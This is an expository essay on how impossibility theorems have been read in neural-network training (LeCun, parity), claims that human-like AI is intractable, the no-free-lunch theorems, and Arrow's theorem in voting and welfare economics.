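The most useful testimony comes from Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks for recognizing images. In *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* (2007), he told machine learning researchers that their community was suffering from "convexivitis". According to his slides, many people had feared the lack of convergence guarantees ever since backpropagation appeared. LeCun does not mention NP-hardness, but he does discuss positive theorems, which show that SVMs and similar methods can approximate any function and which bound their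 errors on new data. He complained that people treated these theorems as a reason to look no further. These guarantees probably attracted more researchers to SVMs than Blum and Rivest's theorem drove away from neural networks.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, LeCun reports an error rate of 1.4% for an SVM and 1.6% for an ordinary two-layer network. Someone who wanted a general-purpose method could reasonably choose the SVM, which was also easier to train reliably. Convolutional networks did better than both, at 0.6% to 0.8%. On images of objects in shifted positions against cluttered backgrounds, the SVM misclassified 43.3% and a convolutional network that used two camera views misclassified 7.8%. Accuracy therefore cannot explain why so few people used convolutional networks. In one slide, LeCun rejects the idea that "only Yann can do it" and points to a version that a programmer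 named Mike O'Neill had put online, so these networks evidently had a reputation for needing special skill.

LeCun was promoting convolutional networks and had a reason to make the alternative look timid. But the talk also describes researchers in speech and handwriting recognition who kept using non-convex models because they worked better. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar list the hardness of training among the barriers behind the "AI winters", periods when funding and confidence fell. But they claim only that the history is compatible with such barriers, and say the theorems did not cause the winters by themselves.

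Some funders continued to support neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began a small programme under Geoffrey Hinton, which brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others still working on them. The three later wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012, when one won a competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* calls this misleading because convolutional networks had already beaten humans in a traffic-sign contest in 2011, though that example moves the revival back by only a year.

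### Why gradient descent works anyway

LeCun attributed the success of gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small weight changes guided by backpropagation, to the size of the network. Gradient descent is unreliable when a network is just large enough for its task, and much more consistent when the network is far larger. The loss surface of a large network has many valleys, but many of them are equally good. For example, swapping two hidden units gives a different set of weights that computes the same function. In slides two years later, LeCun (2009) says that the loss surface of a large network "will be horrible! (not really, actually)". By this account, the three-node problem is an unfavourable case because it allows no spare units.

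Blum and Rivest proved that finding perfect weights for a small fixed network is hard on some data sets, whereas engineers wanted good weights for a large network on their own data. The proof therefore did not conflict with the empirical evidence, although LeCun drew the general lesson that "the theory is wrong" when the two disagree.

Those data also differ from the ones in the proofs. Kearns and Valiant's examples are ciphertexts, which cryptographers design to hide any pattern, while photographs and sentences are full of patterns. This observation is hard to turn into a theorem. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that efficient algorithms even for two-layer networks seem to need assumptions about both the inputs and the weights. In 2021, Awasthi and colleagues found such an algorithm for inputs that follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and weights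 that satisfy a condition ruling out near-redundant hidden units. Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so results like this prove that easy cases exist but do not explain why networks succeed in practice.

### Parity

Gradient descent does fail on some simple problems. Suppose random n-bit strings are labeled by whether an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are on. A guess that gets the subset wrong by a single bit predicts the label correctly only half the time, so getting closer to the right subset brings no improvement until the guess is exactly right.

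A short calculation shows how little the gradient depends on the secret subset. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the error is squared, the only part of each weight's gradient that depends on the subset is the average of the label multiplied by g, where g is the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. Because the labels from two different subsets are uncorrelated, the squares of these averages, added up over all 2ⁿ possible subsets of n bits, total at most the average of g². For a typical subset, the average is therefore at most about 2^(−n/2) times the size of g. With 100 bits, that factor is roughly 10⁻¹⁵, and distinguishing the average from chance variation would take on the order of 10³⁰ examples.

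Other algorithms solve the same problem easily, because each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than n examples are usually enough to find the subset. This method fails if some of the labels are wrong, and cryptographers have designed systems on the assumption that no fast method can handle such errors. Seeing intermediate results would make the problem much easier for a network. As LeCun points out, n − 1 XOR gates arranged in a tree compute the parity of n bits, and a network that saw the result at every gate would only have to learn XOR.

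### A theorem about human-like AI

A recent dispute depends on the same distinction between all data and particular data. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. One co-author, Federico Adolfi, also worked on the circuit-discovery theorems.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw perfect samples of situations and the ways humans behave in them, and can use any learning method. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that chooses a human-like behaviour noticeably more often than random choice would, but doesn't have to succeed every time. In symbols, the program A must satisfy Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), where s is a situation, B_s is the set of behaviours humans might show in it, B is the set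 of all behaviours, and ε(n) shrinks no faster than one over some power of the situation's length n.

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can sample strings with one-bit labels, knowing that either a small, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no program of that size does appreciably better than chance. The solver must determine which is true, a task Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. A method that achieved Dr. Ingenia's task would make this possible, because one could run the method several times on the samples and test whether any of the resulting programs beat chance on new samples. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and that AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys" of human cognition.

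Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the informal argument and the proof. The samples come from human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof they can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" changes nothing in the mathematics, so the argument would equally show that networks cannot learn to classify ImageNet, or even to tell whether an image is brighter than medium grey. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, writes that the proof does establish that some efficiently sampled functions are not learnable under standard assumptions, which theorists have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

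Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they gave the engineer perfect data and a low target. Guerzhoy replies that they also made the task harder by requiring success on distributions unrelated to people. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess.

Appealing to encryption would be a weak way to repair the proof. Humans can encrypt by hand, and nobody can learn to predict the results without the key. But leaving the key and the working out of the data makes the task artificial, and a system could fail at it and still be very human-like. Guerzhoy claims only that this theorem leaves open whether human-like AI is learnable.

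The target is also low enough to cast doubt on the conclusion, because language models already continue human-written text far better than random choice would. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that the theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but then it does not show that any particular system, or any system built in the next few decades, must fail. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in a psychology journal, still cites the theorem as showing that AI systems cannot realistically scale up to human cognition in the foreseeable future.

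## The no-free-lunch theorems

Guerzhoy's objection, that a theorem about all possible data may not hold for the data people produce, was central to an older debate in machine learning over the no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. These theorems show that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, and so do all search methods. Some readers concluded that no general-purpose method can be good, and one used the theorems to argue against evolution. Hardly anyone disputes the proofs, but people disagree about whether that average is relevant to the problems they want to solve.

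### The theorem for learning

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, considered a learner that sees some inputs with their labels and has to predict the labels of the rest. In the simplest version, the symbols are:

- f is the target, the true rule that gives every input its label;
- d is the training set, which contains m inputs and their labels under f;
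- h is the hypothesis, the learner's guess at f after seeing d;
- C is the cost, the fraction of inputs outside d that h labels wrongly.

For any two learning algorithms A and B,

E(C | d, A) = E(C | d, B).

Here E(C | d, A) is the average cost of A's hypothesis after training on d, with equal weight on every f that agrees with d. If there are two possible labels, both sides equal 1/2. The equation can fail if some wrong answers have a higher cost than others.

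Suppose there are only three inputs, a, b and c, and each has the label 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. A learner sees the labels of a and b and has to guess the label of c. One learner guesses that c has the same label as b, and another guesses the opposite.

| True labels of a, b, c | Guess: same as b | Guess: opposite of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
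| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |

Each of these learners is wrong for four of the eight functions, so its average error is 1/2. Any other learner has the same average, because its guess can depend only on the two labels it has seen, and each pair of labels fits one function with c = 0 and one with c = 1. For example, after seeing a = 1 and b = 1, a learner that expects the pattern to continue guesses c = 1, which is right for only one of the two remaining functions.

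The algorithms have the same distribution of errors as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction algorithms. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

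Wolpert's best-known example concerns cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning algorithms. A researcher holds back part of the data, tests each candidate on that part and picks the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but picks the one with the most errors. The theorem implies that the two procedures are equally good on average.

### The theorem for search

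In search, the task is to find a good solution by trying candidates one at a time. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, take a finite set X of candidates and a function f that gives each one a cost from a finite set Y. The algorithm knows nothing about f except the costs of the candidates it has tried. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(y | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, a₂).

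In this equation, y is a sequence of m costs, and P(y | f, m, a₁) is the probability that a₁ produces exactly that sequence in its first m trials on f. The sum runs over every possible f. Repeated trials of the same candidate do not count. The lowest cost found, or any similar measure of success, can be calculated from y, so all algorithms have the same average success. For example, an algorithm that always moves to the lowest-cost neighboring candidate does no better on average than one that always moves to the highest-cost neighbor.

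Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* (1996) gives a simple argument for this. In it, an adversary makes up the function during the search, drawing a random value whenever the algorithm tries a new candidate, so every function is equally likely. The algorithm chooses which candidate to try, but its choice doesn't affect the value the adversary draws.

### What the average assumes

Averaging over all functions equally amounts to assuming that the label of every unseen input is an independent coin toss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 critique by Rao and colleagues, who described this as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Nearly all functions have no pattern to find. A bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) implies that fewer than one in 10²⁹ strings of labels can come from a program at least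 100 bits shorter than the string.

Wolpert wrote in his 1996 paper that he was not suggesting that algorithms are equivalent in practice. He and Macready also wrote that the problems a practitioner faces will never be uniformly distributed. They used the uniform average mainly for theoretical reasons.

In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley worked out exactly which sets of functions the no-free-lunch result holds for. Igel and Toussaint state the theorem in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If all the functions in a set F are equally likely, then all search algorithms have the same average performance on F if and only if F is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among the candidates always gives a function in the set. With four candidates, for example, the four functions that give one candidate a value of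 1 and the others 0 form a closed set. If we add a single function that gives two candidates a value of 1 and the others 0, the set is no longer closed, because the other functions of that kind are missing.

Igel and Toussaint also counted the closed sets. Shuffling never changes how many candidates have each cost, so a closed set must contain either all the functions with a given tally of costs or none of them. If |X| is the number of candidates and |Y| the number of possible costs, there are

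k = (|X| + |Y| − 1)! / (|X|! (|Y| − 1)!)

tallies. That makes 2ᵏ − 1 closed sets, not counting the empty one, out of 2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1 sets in total. With three candidates and two costs, the tallies are zero, one, two or three 1s, so k = 4 and 15 of the 255 sets are closed. With eight candidates, Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, put the fraction at about 10⁻⁷⁴.

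This count is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that a set picked at random from all possible sets is almost certainly not closed, but nobody picks problems that way. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, points out that the count treats all sets as equally likely, which repeats the mistake of the original average.

Igel and Toussaint's better argument is that in most real problems some candidates are neighbors, and neighbors have fairly similar objective values. On a map of the world's altitudes, the summit of Everest is never next to a square at sea level. Shuffling the altitudes could put them side by side, so a set of realistic maps is not closed under permutation. The sharpened theorem then guarantees that some algorithms differ on some measure of performance. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer", because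 nobody can learn from it which algorithm is better or by how much.

### Overreadings

Many researchers took the theorems to mean that no general-purpose method can be good. McDermott quotes Ho and Pepyne, who wrote in 2002 that one strategy can outperform another only if it is "specialized to the specific problem under consideration". A simple counterexample is a hill climber that changes one bit at a time and keeps any improvement. It easily beats random search at finding the string of bits with the most 1s, and it also works on many other tasks. McDermott argues that generic algorithms are already specialized to the kind of problem people care about, because researchers have kept the ones that worked. Such an algorithm must do worse than random on other functions, but these may all be functions nobody wants to optimize.

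The theorem also applies to one fixed set of candidates at a time, so success at planning delivery routes does not imply failure at fitting curves, where the candidates are different. The theorem does not apply even within route planning. Two tours that share most of their roads have similar lengths, and the theorem requires arbitrarily shuffling the lengths among the tours, which destroys that similarity. McDermott raises this requirement in reply to Woodward and Neil, who argued that the theorem does apply because relabeling the cities in a traveling salesman problem gives another such problem.

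A second conclusion was that comparing algorithms is pointless. Wolpert and Macready warned that comparisons on a few sample problems are "of limited utility" and that people should be very wary of generalizing from them. This is good advice about small benchmarks, but under the uniform average, researchers could learn nothing about the next problem from any amount of testing, and the same would apply to every experiment in physics. Martin Sewell accepts this consequence on his website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, where he describes Wolpert's result as one that "calls the whole of science into question". It is more reasonable to conclude that the uniform average describes the world poorly.

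Other researchers treated their benchmarks as evidence for the theorems. When several algorithms gave different results across 42 traffic simulations, Ciuffo and Punzo wrote that this "proves the validity" of the theorems in their field. McDermott objects that 42 experiments are far too few for the theorems to apply. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) has since examined the more useful question of when the uniform average stops matching benchmark results.

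The intelligent-design advocate William Dembski applied the theorems to evolution in the book *No Free Lunch: Why Specified Complexity Cannot be Purchased Without Intelligence*. He argued that evolution, as a search process, can do no better than blind chance unless an intelligence has given it information about its goal. According to Wikipedia's article *No-free-lunch theorem*, Wolpert said that Dembski had misapplied the theorems and called the treatment "written in jello".

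Dembski's argument works only if fitness is spread over possible genomes as if at random. But a genome with one small mutation usually produces an organism about as fit as its parent, so the condition of the sharpened theorem fails. Physics and chemistry explain why similar genomes have similar effects, and the theorems have no bearing on why the laws of nature are so orderly. McDermott also lists coevolution, in which an individual's success depends on its competitors, among the situations where no-free-lunch results can fail. Culberson had already wondered in 1996 how life could arise despite the theorems, and doubted that natural evolution is an attempt to optimize a function at all.

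### Effects on research

The productive lesson was that a method succeeds because its assumptions fit the problem, so researchers should find out what those assumptions are. These assumptions are called inductive biases. A convolutional network, for example, is built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. The idea is older than the theorems, since Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning without bias is futile, but Wolpert's proof made it hard to ignore. The proof also refutes the popular explanation that neural networks work because they can approximate any function, since networks with one hidden unit for each positive example can do that too and are useless for prediction.

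In optimization, the same lesson supported work on algorithm selection, which means choosing a method based on measured features of the problem. John Rice had formulated this task in 1976. Kate Smith-Miles later used his work and the theorems to argue for studying the characteristics of problems instead of treating them as black boxes. McDermott considers this good practice whether or not the theorems apply. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) still cites the theorems to argue for designing algorithms for specific classes of problems.

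The clearest effect was on evolutionary computation, the study of algorithms that imitate natural selection. Culberson described much controversy among its researchers. Earlier conference papers had claimed that one way of recombining candidate solutions was better than another, often without saying on which problems. After the theorems, researchers making such a claim had to specify the problems. McDermott reproduces an earlier diagram in which a "robust" algorithm beats random search on every problem, and says that anyone making that claim today would be marked as a crank.

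It is harder to show that the theorems changed what most people in the field worked on. By summer 2020 the 1997 paper alone had more than 10,000 citations, but McDermott suspects that many authors cite it only to protect themselves from reviewers. Some used it to make algorithms of doubtful novelty, with far-fetched metaphors from nature, look respectable. *BMR and BWR* (2024) cites a review of 111 recent articles proposing optimization algorithms, of which only 43% mentioned the theorem. According to *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (2024), two journals now strongly discourage metaphor-based algorithms, but the reason is that several well-known ones turned out to contain nothing new. McDermott also found no case of anyone using the theorems to demonstrate a limit on performance in practice. None of this evidence concerns grants, so it cannot show whether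 the theorems affected funding.

Some researchers think the field still takes the theorems too lightly. In *No Free Lunch*, an introduction to the 1997 paper for the Santa Fe Institute Press, Strauss and Balasubramanian write that many papers would never appear if authors had to explain how they got around the theorem. An author could usually do this in a sentence by naming the structure that the algorithm exploits, so the requirement would mostly stop papers by people who do not know why their algorithm works.

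### Guarantees relative to a model

Learning theorists can prove some algorithms better than others, which seems to contradict the claim that all algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain this by distinguishing two ways of describing a learning algorithm. Wolpert describes it as a function of the data alone, so its bias must be fixed. But many standard algorithms also take a model as input, meaning a set of candidate rules that the user considers plausible. We can reasonably judge such an algorithm by how well it uses whatever model it is given.

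Empirical risk minimization picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the model contains 1,000 rules and the learner sees 10,000 random examples, a standard bound shows that, with 99% probability, the chosen rule's error rate is within five percentage points of the best rule's, whatever the true labels are. Picking the rule with the most errors has no such guarantee. The guarantee does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because if all 1,000 rules are bad, the chosen rule will be bad too.

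Wolpert objects that such guarantees are calculated for a fixed target, over all the training sets it might produce, whereas a researcher has one training set and does not know the target. The guarantees also usually include errors on inputs the learner has already seen. In a uniformly random world, a rule that is wrong on 5% of the training data would still be wrong on half of the unseen inputs.

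That is true, but if the labels were random, the researcher would almost never find a rule with an error rate of 5%. The best of the 1,000 rules would typically be wrong on about 48% of the 10,000 examples. An error rate of 5% is therefore overwhelming evidence of a pattern, unless one was practically certain beforehand that there are no patterns, and using the uniform average means starting with that certainty.

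Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, defends the theorems without defending the uniform average as a description of reality. If P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f, and D(f) is the probability that an algorithm reaches a given level of performance on f, its overall probability of reaching that level is

Σ_f P(f) D(f).

An algorithm's performance therefore depends on how well it matches the problems it is applied to. Knowing that P, the distribution over problems, is not uniform does not identify a good algorithm, because different non-uniform distributions favor different algorithms. Wolpert shows that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible P. Anyone who prefers cross-validation to anti-cross-validation is therefore making an assumption about the world, one that Wolpert says nobody has managed to state formally.

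Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this has the same problem, since nothing justifies giving all distributions equal weight either. They think Wolpert has to justify the uniform average, and that critics were wrong to accept the burden of proving that the world is orderly. They keep a weaker theorem that needs no average: every algorithm that uses data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Wolpert is right that mathematics alone cannot justify learning from experience, whether by people or by machines. David Hume made much the same point in the eighteenth century.

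### Simplicity in data and networks

Goldblum and colleagues asked what real data have in common. They measured the complexity of a set of labels by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. They then proved a no-free-lunch theorem showing that, on random labels, a classifier can beat guessing only to the extent that its description is long compared with the data. If the description takes one million bits and there are 100 million random labels, the classifier can save at most about 0.01 bits per label.

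Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of image and tabular datasets far below the length that random labels would need. They also arranged tabular data, including data on airline delays, as images and gave it to convolutional networks designed for vision. The networks still generalized, although the data had no spatial structure. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned much higher probability to number sequences generated by short formulas than to more complex ones, and even randomly initialized language models assigned higher probability to simpler sequences.

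Goldblum and colleagues conclude from this that one flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can handle a wide range of problems. The field's history supports them, since transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have replaced separate specialized systems for text and images. Wolpert answered earlier arguments of this kind by saying that they assume a distribution of problems that favors short programs, and so are consistent with the theorems. He is correct, but Goldblum and colleagues also give evidence that real data fit the assumption.

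Schumacher, Vose and Whitley noted that a no-free-lunch result can hold whether or not the set of functions is compressible. For example, a password check that accepts one string and rejects all others has a short description. But the set of all such checks is closed under permutation, so no method of guessing passwords is better on average than any other. A learner that only has to predict whether a given string will work, however, can answer "no" every time and almost always be right.

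### A byword for irrelevance

Among people who write about AI alignment, the theorems have become a standard example of an impossibility result that does not matter in practice. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an article on a website that explains alignment ideas, gives the usual reason, which is that the theorems concern all possible universes and ours is unusually orderly. It adds that any argument from these theorems that machine intelligence is impossible must be wrong, because it would also rule out human intelligence. The article allows for exceptions, such as the second law of thermodynamics, which it counts as a no-free-lunch theorem in a broad sense and which does rule out perpetual motion.

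Arbital extends the argument to NP-hardness and undecidability, where it is less secure. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is roughly NP-hard, for example, but organisms have a more relaxed goal. They need only proteins that fold reliably, whether or not they reach that shape. However, an orderly universe is not enough to escape an NP-hardness proof. The traveling salesman problem is highly ordered, since a short list of distances determines the length of every tour, but it is still hard in the worst case unless P = NP. Culberson similarly argued in 1996 that the no-free-lunch theorems restrict search algorithms much less than the standard conjectures of complexity theory do.

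The appeal to the human brain is also hard to reuse. It works because brains are a working example of general intelligence, but nobody has a fast method that finds the smallest circuit in any given network. Some recent theorems about explanations of models are also called no-free-lunch theorems, but they rest on different assumptions, so Arbital's reasons for dismissing Wolpert's theorem do not automatically apply to them.

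## Arrow's theorem and the study of voting and welfare

Writers on AI alignment tend to treat the no-free-lunch theorems as harmless. Economists and political scientists took Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about combining individual rankings into a group ranking much more seriously. Some readers concluded that "the will of the people" is an empty phrase, and others that economists had no way to judge whether a policy makes a society better off. Meanwhile, researchers weakened Arrow's conditions one at a time to see what became possible, and built a new field called social choice theory.

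The question came out of military research. In the late 1940s Arrow, still a graduate student, spent time at the RAND Corporation, which worked for the US Air Force. Analysts there wanted to use game theory to study conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Olaf Helmer asked how they could treat a nation as one player with one set of preferences. Arrow thought economists had already solved this, but when he tried to write the solution down, he found it did not work.

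### The cycle and the theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet had described the basic difficulty in 1785. Suppose three voters rank three options, from best to worse:

- voter 1: A, B, C
- voter 2: B, C, A
- voter 3: C, A, B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever option the three choose, two of them would prefer the same alternative.

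Condorcet and his successors studied voting methods one by one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow instead listed properties that a method should have and asked which methods have them. The modern version has five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works whatever rankings people have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
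- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- **Nondictatorship:** there is no single person whose preference for one option over another always becomes society's, whatever everyone else prefers.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** society's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on where anyone places a third option.

Arrow's theorem is that no method meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people. Majority voting between pairs meets the last three conditions but can produce a cycle. With only two options, no cycle can form, and majority voting meets all five.

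The method receives only rankings, which don't record how strongly voters feel. In the example, voter 3 may barely prefer C to A, while C would ruin voter 1. Arrow left out strength of feeling on purpose. He called a person's utility (roughly, how satisfied that person is) "a psychic magnitude in his mind" and thought it made no sense to add it to another person's. Asking everyone to score the options from 0 to 10 would not help by itself, because Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains unless different people's scores are comparable.

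### Why only a dictator is left

The standard proof concerns decisive groups. A group of voters is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, society does too, whatever everyone else prefers. The weak Pareto condition makes the group of all voters decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating the argument leads to a decisive group with one member, who is a dictator.

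The proof begins by showing that a group that can decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose society ranks x above y when all members of some group prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Now add a third option, z, and let the members rank the options x, y, z, while everyone else puts y above both x and z. Society ranks x above y by assumption and y above z because everyone agrees on that, so it must rank x above z. The outsiders could have ranked x and z either way, and by independence, society's ranking of x and z does not depend on where anyone placed y. Society therefore ranks x above z whenever all the group's members do. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the group is decisive.

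Next, divide a decisive group into two parts. Give everyone in the first part voter 1's ranking from Condorcet's example, everyone in the second part voter 2's, and everyone outside the group voter 3's. Both parts prefer B to C, so society ranks B above C. Only the first part prefers A to C, so if society also ranks A above C, the first part is decisive on its own. Otherwise, society ranks C at least as high as A, and therefore ranks B above A. Only the second part prefers B to A, so the second part is decisive.

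*The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2005) points out that the spreading step amounts to a principle called neutrality. A neutral method depends only on who prefers which option, not on what the options are. That may be acceptable in an election, where a method should not favor particular candidates, but it is much harder to accept when the options are distributions of income.

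### Riker and the popular will

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used such results to attack "populism", his term for the view that elections reveal what the people want and that governments should carry it out. Ingham (2013) quotes him as saying that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

Riker's argument begins with cycles. If the three voters above first choose between A and B and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B and C, A wins, and if they start with A and C, B wins. Whoever sets the agenda therefore chooses the result. Even without a cycle, two reasonable voting methods can select different winners from the same rankings. People may also vote strategically, and politicians can raise new issues to split a majority, so nobody can reliably infer preferences from votes. Riker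 left elections only the modest role of letting citizens remove officials. According to Mackie, a political theorist and Riker's most persistent critic, this reading was close to orthodoxy in American political science, though many social choice theorists never shared it.

Riker's best-known example is the US presidential election of 1860, which Abraham Lincoln won with about 40% of the popular vote against three opponents. Riker estimated how voters would have ranked all four candidates and found a cycle, in which Lincoln beats John Bell, Bell beats Stephen Douglas, and Douglas beats Lincoln. Saunders (2005) notes that the cycle depends on the assumption that Lincoln's voters preferred Bell to Douglas. If enough of them preferred Douglas, he beats both Bell and Lincoln, and the cycle disappears. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *1860 and electoral systems* (2008) reports Mackie's finding that Douglas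 would have won under several common alternatives to the voting method used. Nobody polled voters in 1860, so both reconstructions involve guesswork about second choices, and a cycle that depends on one such guess is weak evidence that cycles decide major events.

*Democracy Defended* (Mackie, 2003) reexamined every serious published example of a cycle and concluded that cycles are not harmful, frequent or incurable enough to threaten democracy. Theoretical estimates can make cycles look more common than they are by treating every ranking as equally likely, an assumption much like the uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorems. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the probability under this assumption is 5.6%. It is about 8.8% with a very large electorate, and it rises with the number of options.

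Estimates of how often cycles occur in real elections vary. Thirty years after Riker's book, *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) introduced a journal issue devoted to testing such claims. In it, Adrian Van Deemen collected published studies of 265 elections and found 25 cycles, or about 9%. That rate is probably too high, because researchers who find a cycle have more reason to publish. Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman constructed 883 three-candidate contests from real ranked ballots and found cycles in only 0.7%.

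Cycles arise much more easily when people vote on how to divide money. Suppose three people are sharing $100, and each wants as much as possible. A split of 50, 50 and 0 loses to 60, 0 and 40, because the first and third people gain. The second split loses to 0, 45 and 55, which loses to the original split. Sen cites this kind of problem as one where majority rule will be thoroughly inconsistent. Mackie's conclusion is therefore more convincing for elections with a few well-known candidates than for every decision a legislature makes.

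Hinich (2005), in a review of Mackie's *Democracy Defended*, called its interpretation of the literature "excessively argumentative". The review article *Can populism be defended* praised Mackie's attack on poorly supported empirical claims but found his explanation of why Riker's theory was wrong less convincing.

Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* argues that it is a mistake to infer an actual cycle from a possible one. Arrow's theorem shows that every method meeting the other conditions fails for some set of rankings, but not that it fails for the rankings a given population has. If most people say yes when asked whether they support a minimum wage, the theorem does not apply, because the question has only two answers. Riker could reply that somebody chose to ask that question instead of offering five different wage levels. This is a good reason to watch who sets the agenda,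 but it does not make the majority's answer meaningless. Riker is still right that different methods can pick different winners, although a simple example can show this without Arrow's theorem.

### The reported death of welfare economics

Welfare economists try to judge whether one state of society is better than another. Early welfare economists were utilitarians and did this by adding up everyone's utility. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins persuaded most economists that comparing one person's utility with another's had no scientific basis. That left them with the Pareto criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if everyone gains but can't be used to judge a change when some people gain and others lose. To judge such changes, Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 proposed a social welfare function, a complete ranking of social states that respects unanimous preferences and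 also reflects ethical judgments about distribution.

Arrow claimed that his theorem covered Bergson's proposal, writing that "we cannot construct a Bergson social welfare function". In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) recalls William Baumol's 1965 remark that statements about the significance of welfare economics had begun to resemble obituaries. But Robbins had already done much of the damage to the field, since Arrow's ban on comparing different people's utilities came from a consensus that Robbins had helped create.

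Samuelson replied that Arrow had answered a different question. Arrow wanted a method that consistently handles every combination of rankings people might have, whereas Bergson needed a social ranking only for the combination they actually have. With three people and three options, there are 13³ = 2,197 possible combinations, because each person can rank the options in 13 ways if ties count. In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and independently Robert Parks, responded by proving versions of the theorem that need only one combination. Most specialists thought this settled the matter, and Fleurbaey and Mongin date the "official death" of welfare economics to 1976–79.

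The new theorems assumed neutrality outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two transfers of money from Peter to Paul. In the first, Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and in the second the reverse is true. Paul favors both transfers and Peter opposes both, so a neutral method must approve both or neither. With only two people, neutrality comes close to dictatorship, because if society sides with Paul in one conflict, it must side with him in all of them. It also can't treat every conflict as a tie, because it would then have to be indifferent between some options that both people rank the same way. Samuelson rejected neutrality as gratuitous.

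Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that Samuelson was right about the outcome, though not about the reason. Bergson's function is also supposed to work for any combination of preferences, so the number of combinations is irrelevant. The relevant point is that Bergson's proposal doesn't require independence or neutrality. In 1978, Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler published a method that comes close to the function Samuelson had sketched. Suppose an economy contains 12 apples and 12 oranges. Ann considers her basket as good as a third of everything, or four of each fruit, and Bob considers his as good as half of everything. The method scores this state by the lower fraction, one third. Giving both people 40% of everything would raise the score to 0.4, so it counts as an improvement even though Bob loses. The method doesn't require comparing Ann's feelings with Bob's. It violates independence because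 it uses their opinions of baskets that may not be available.

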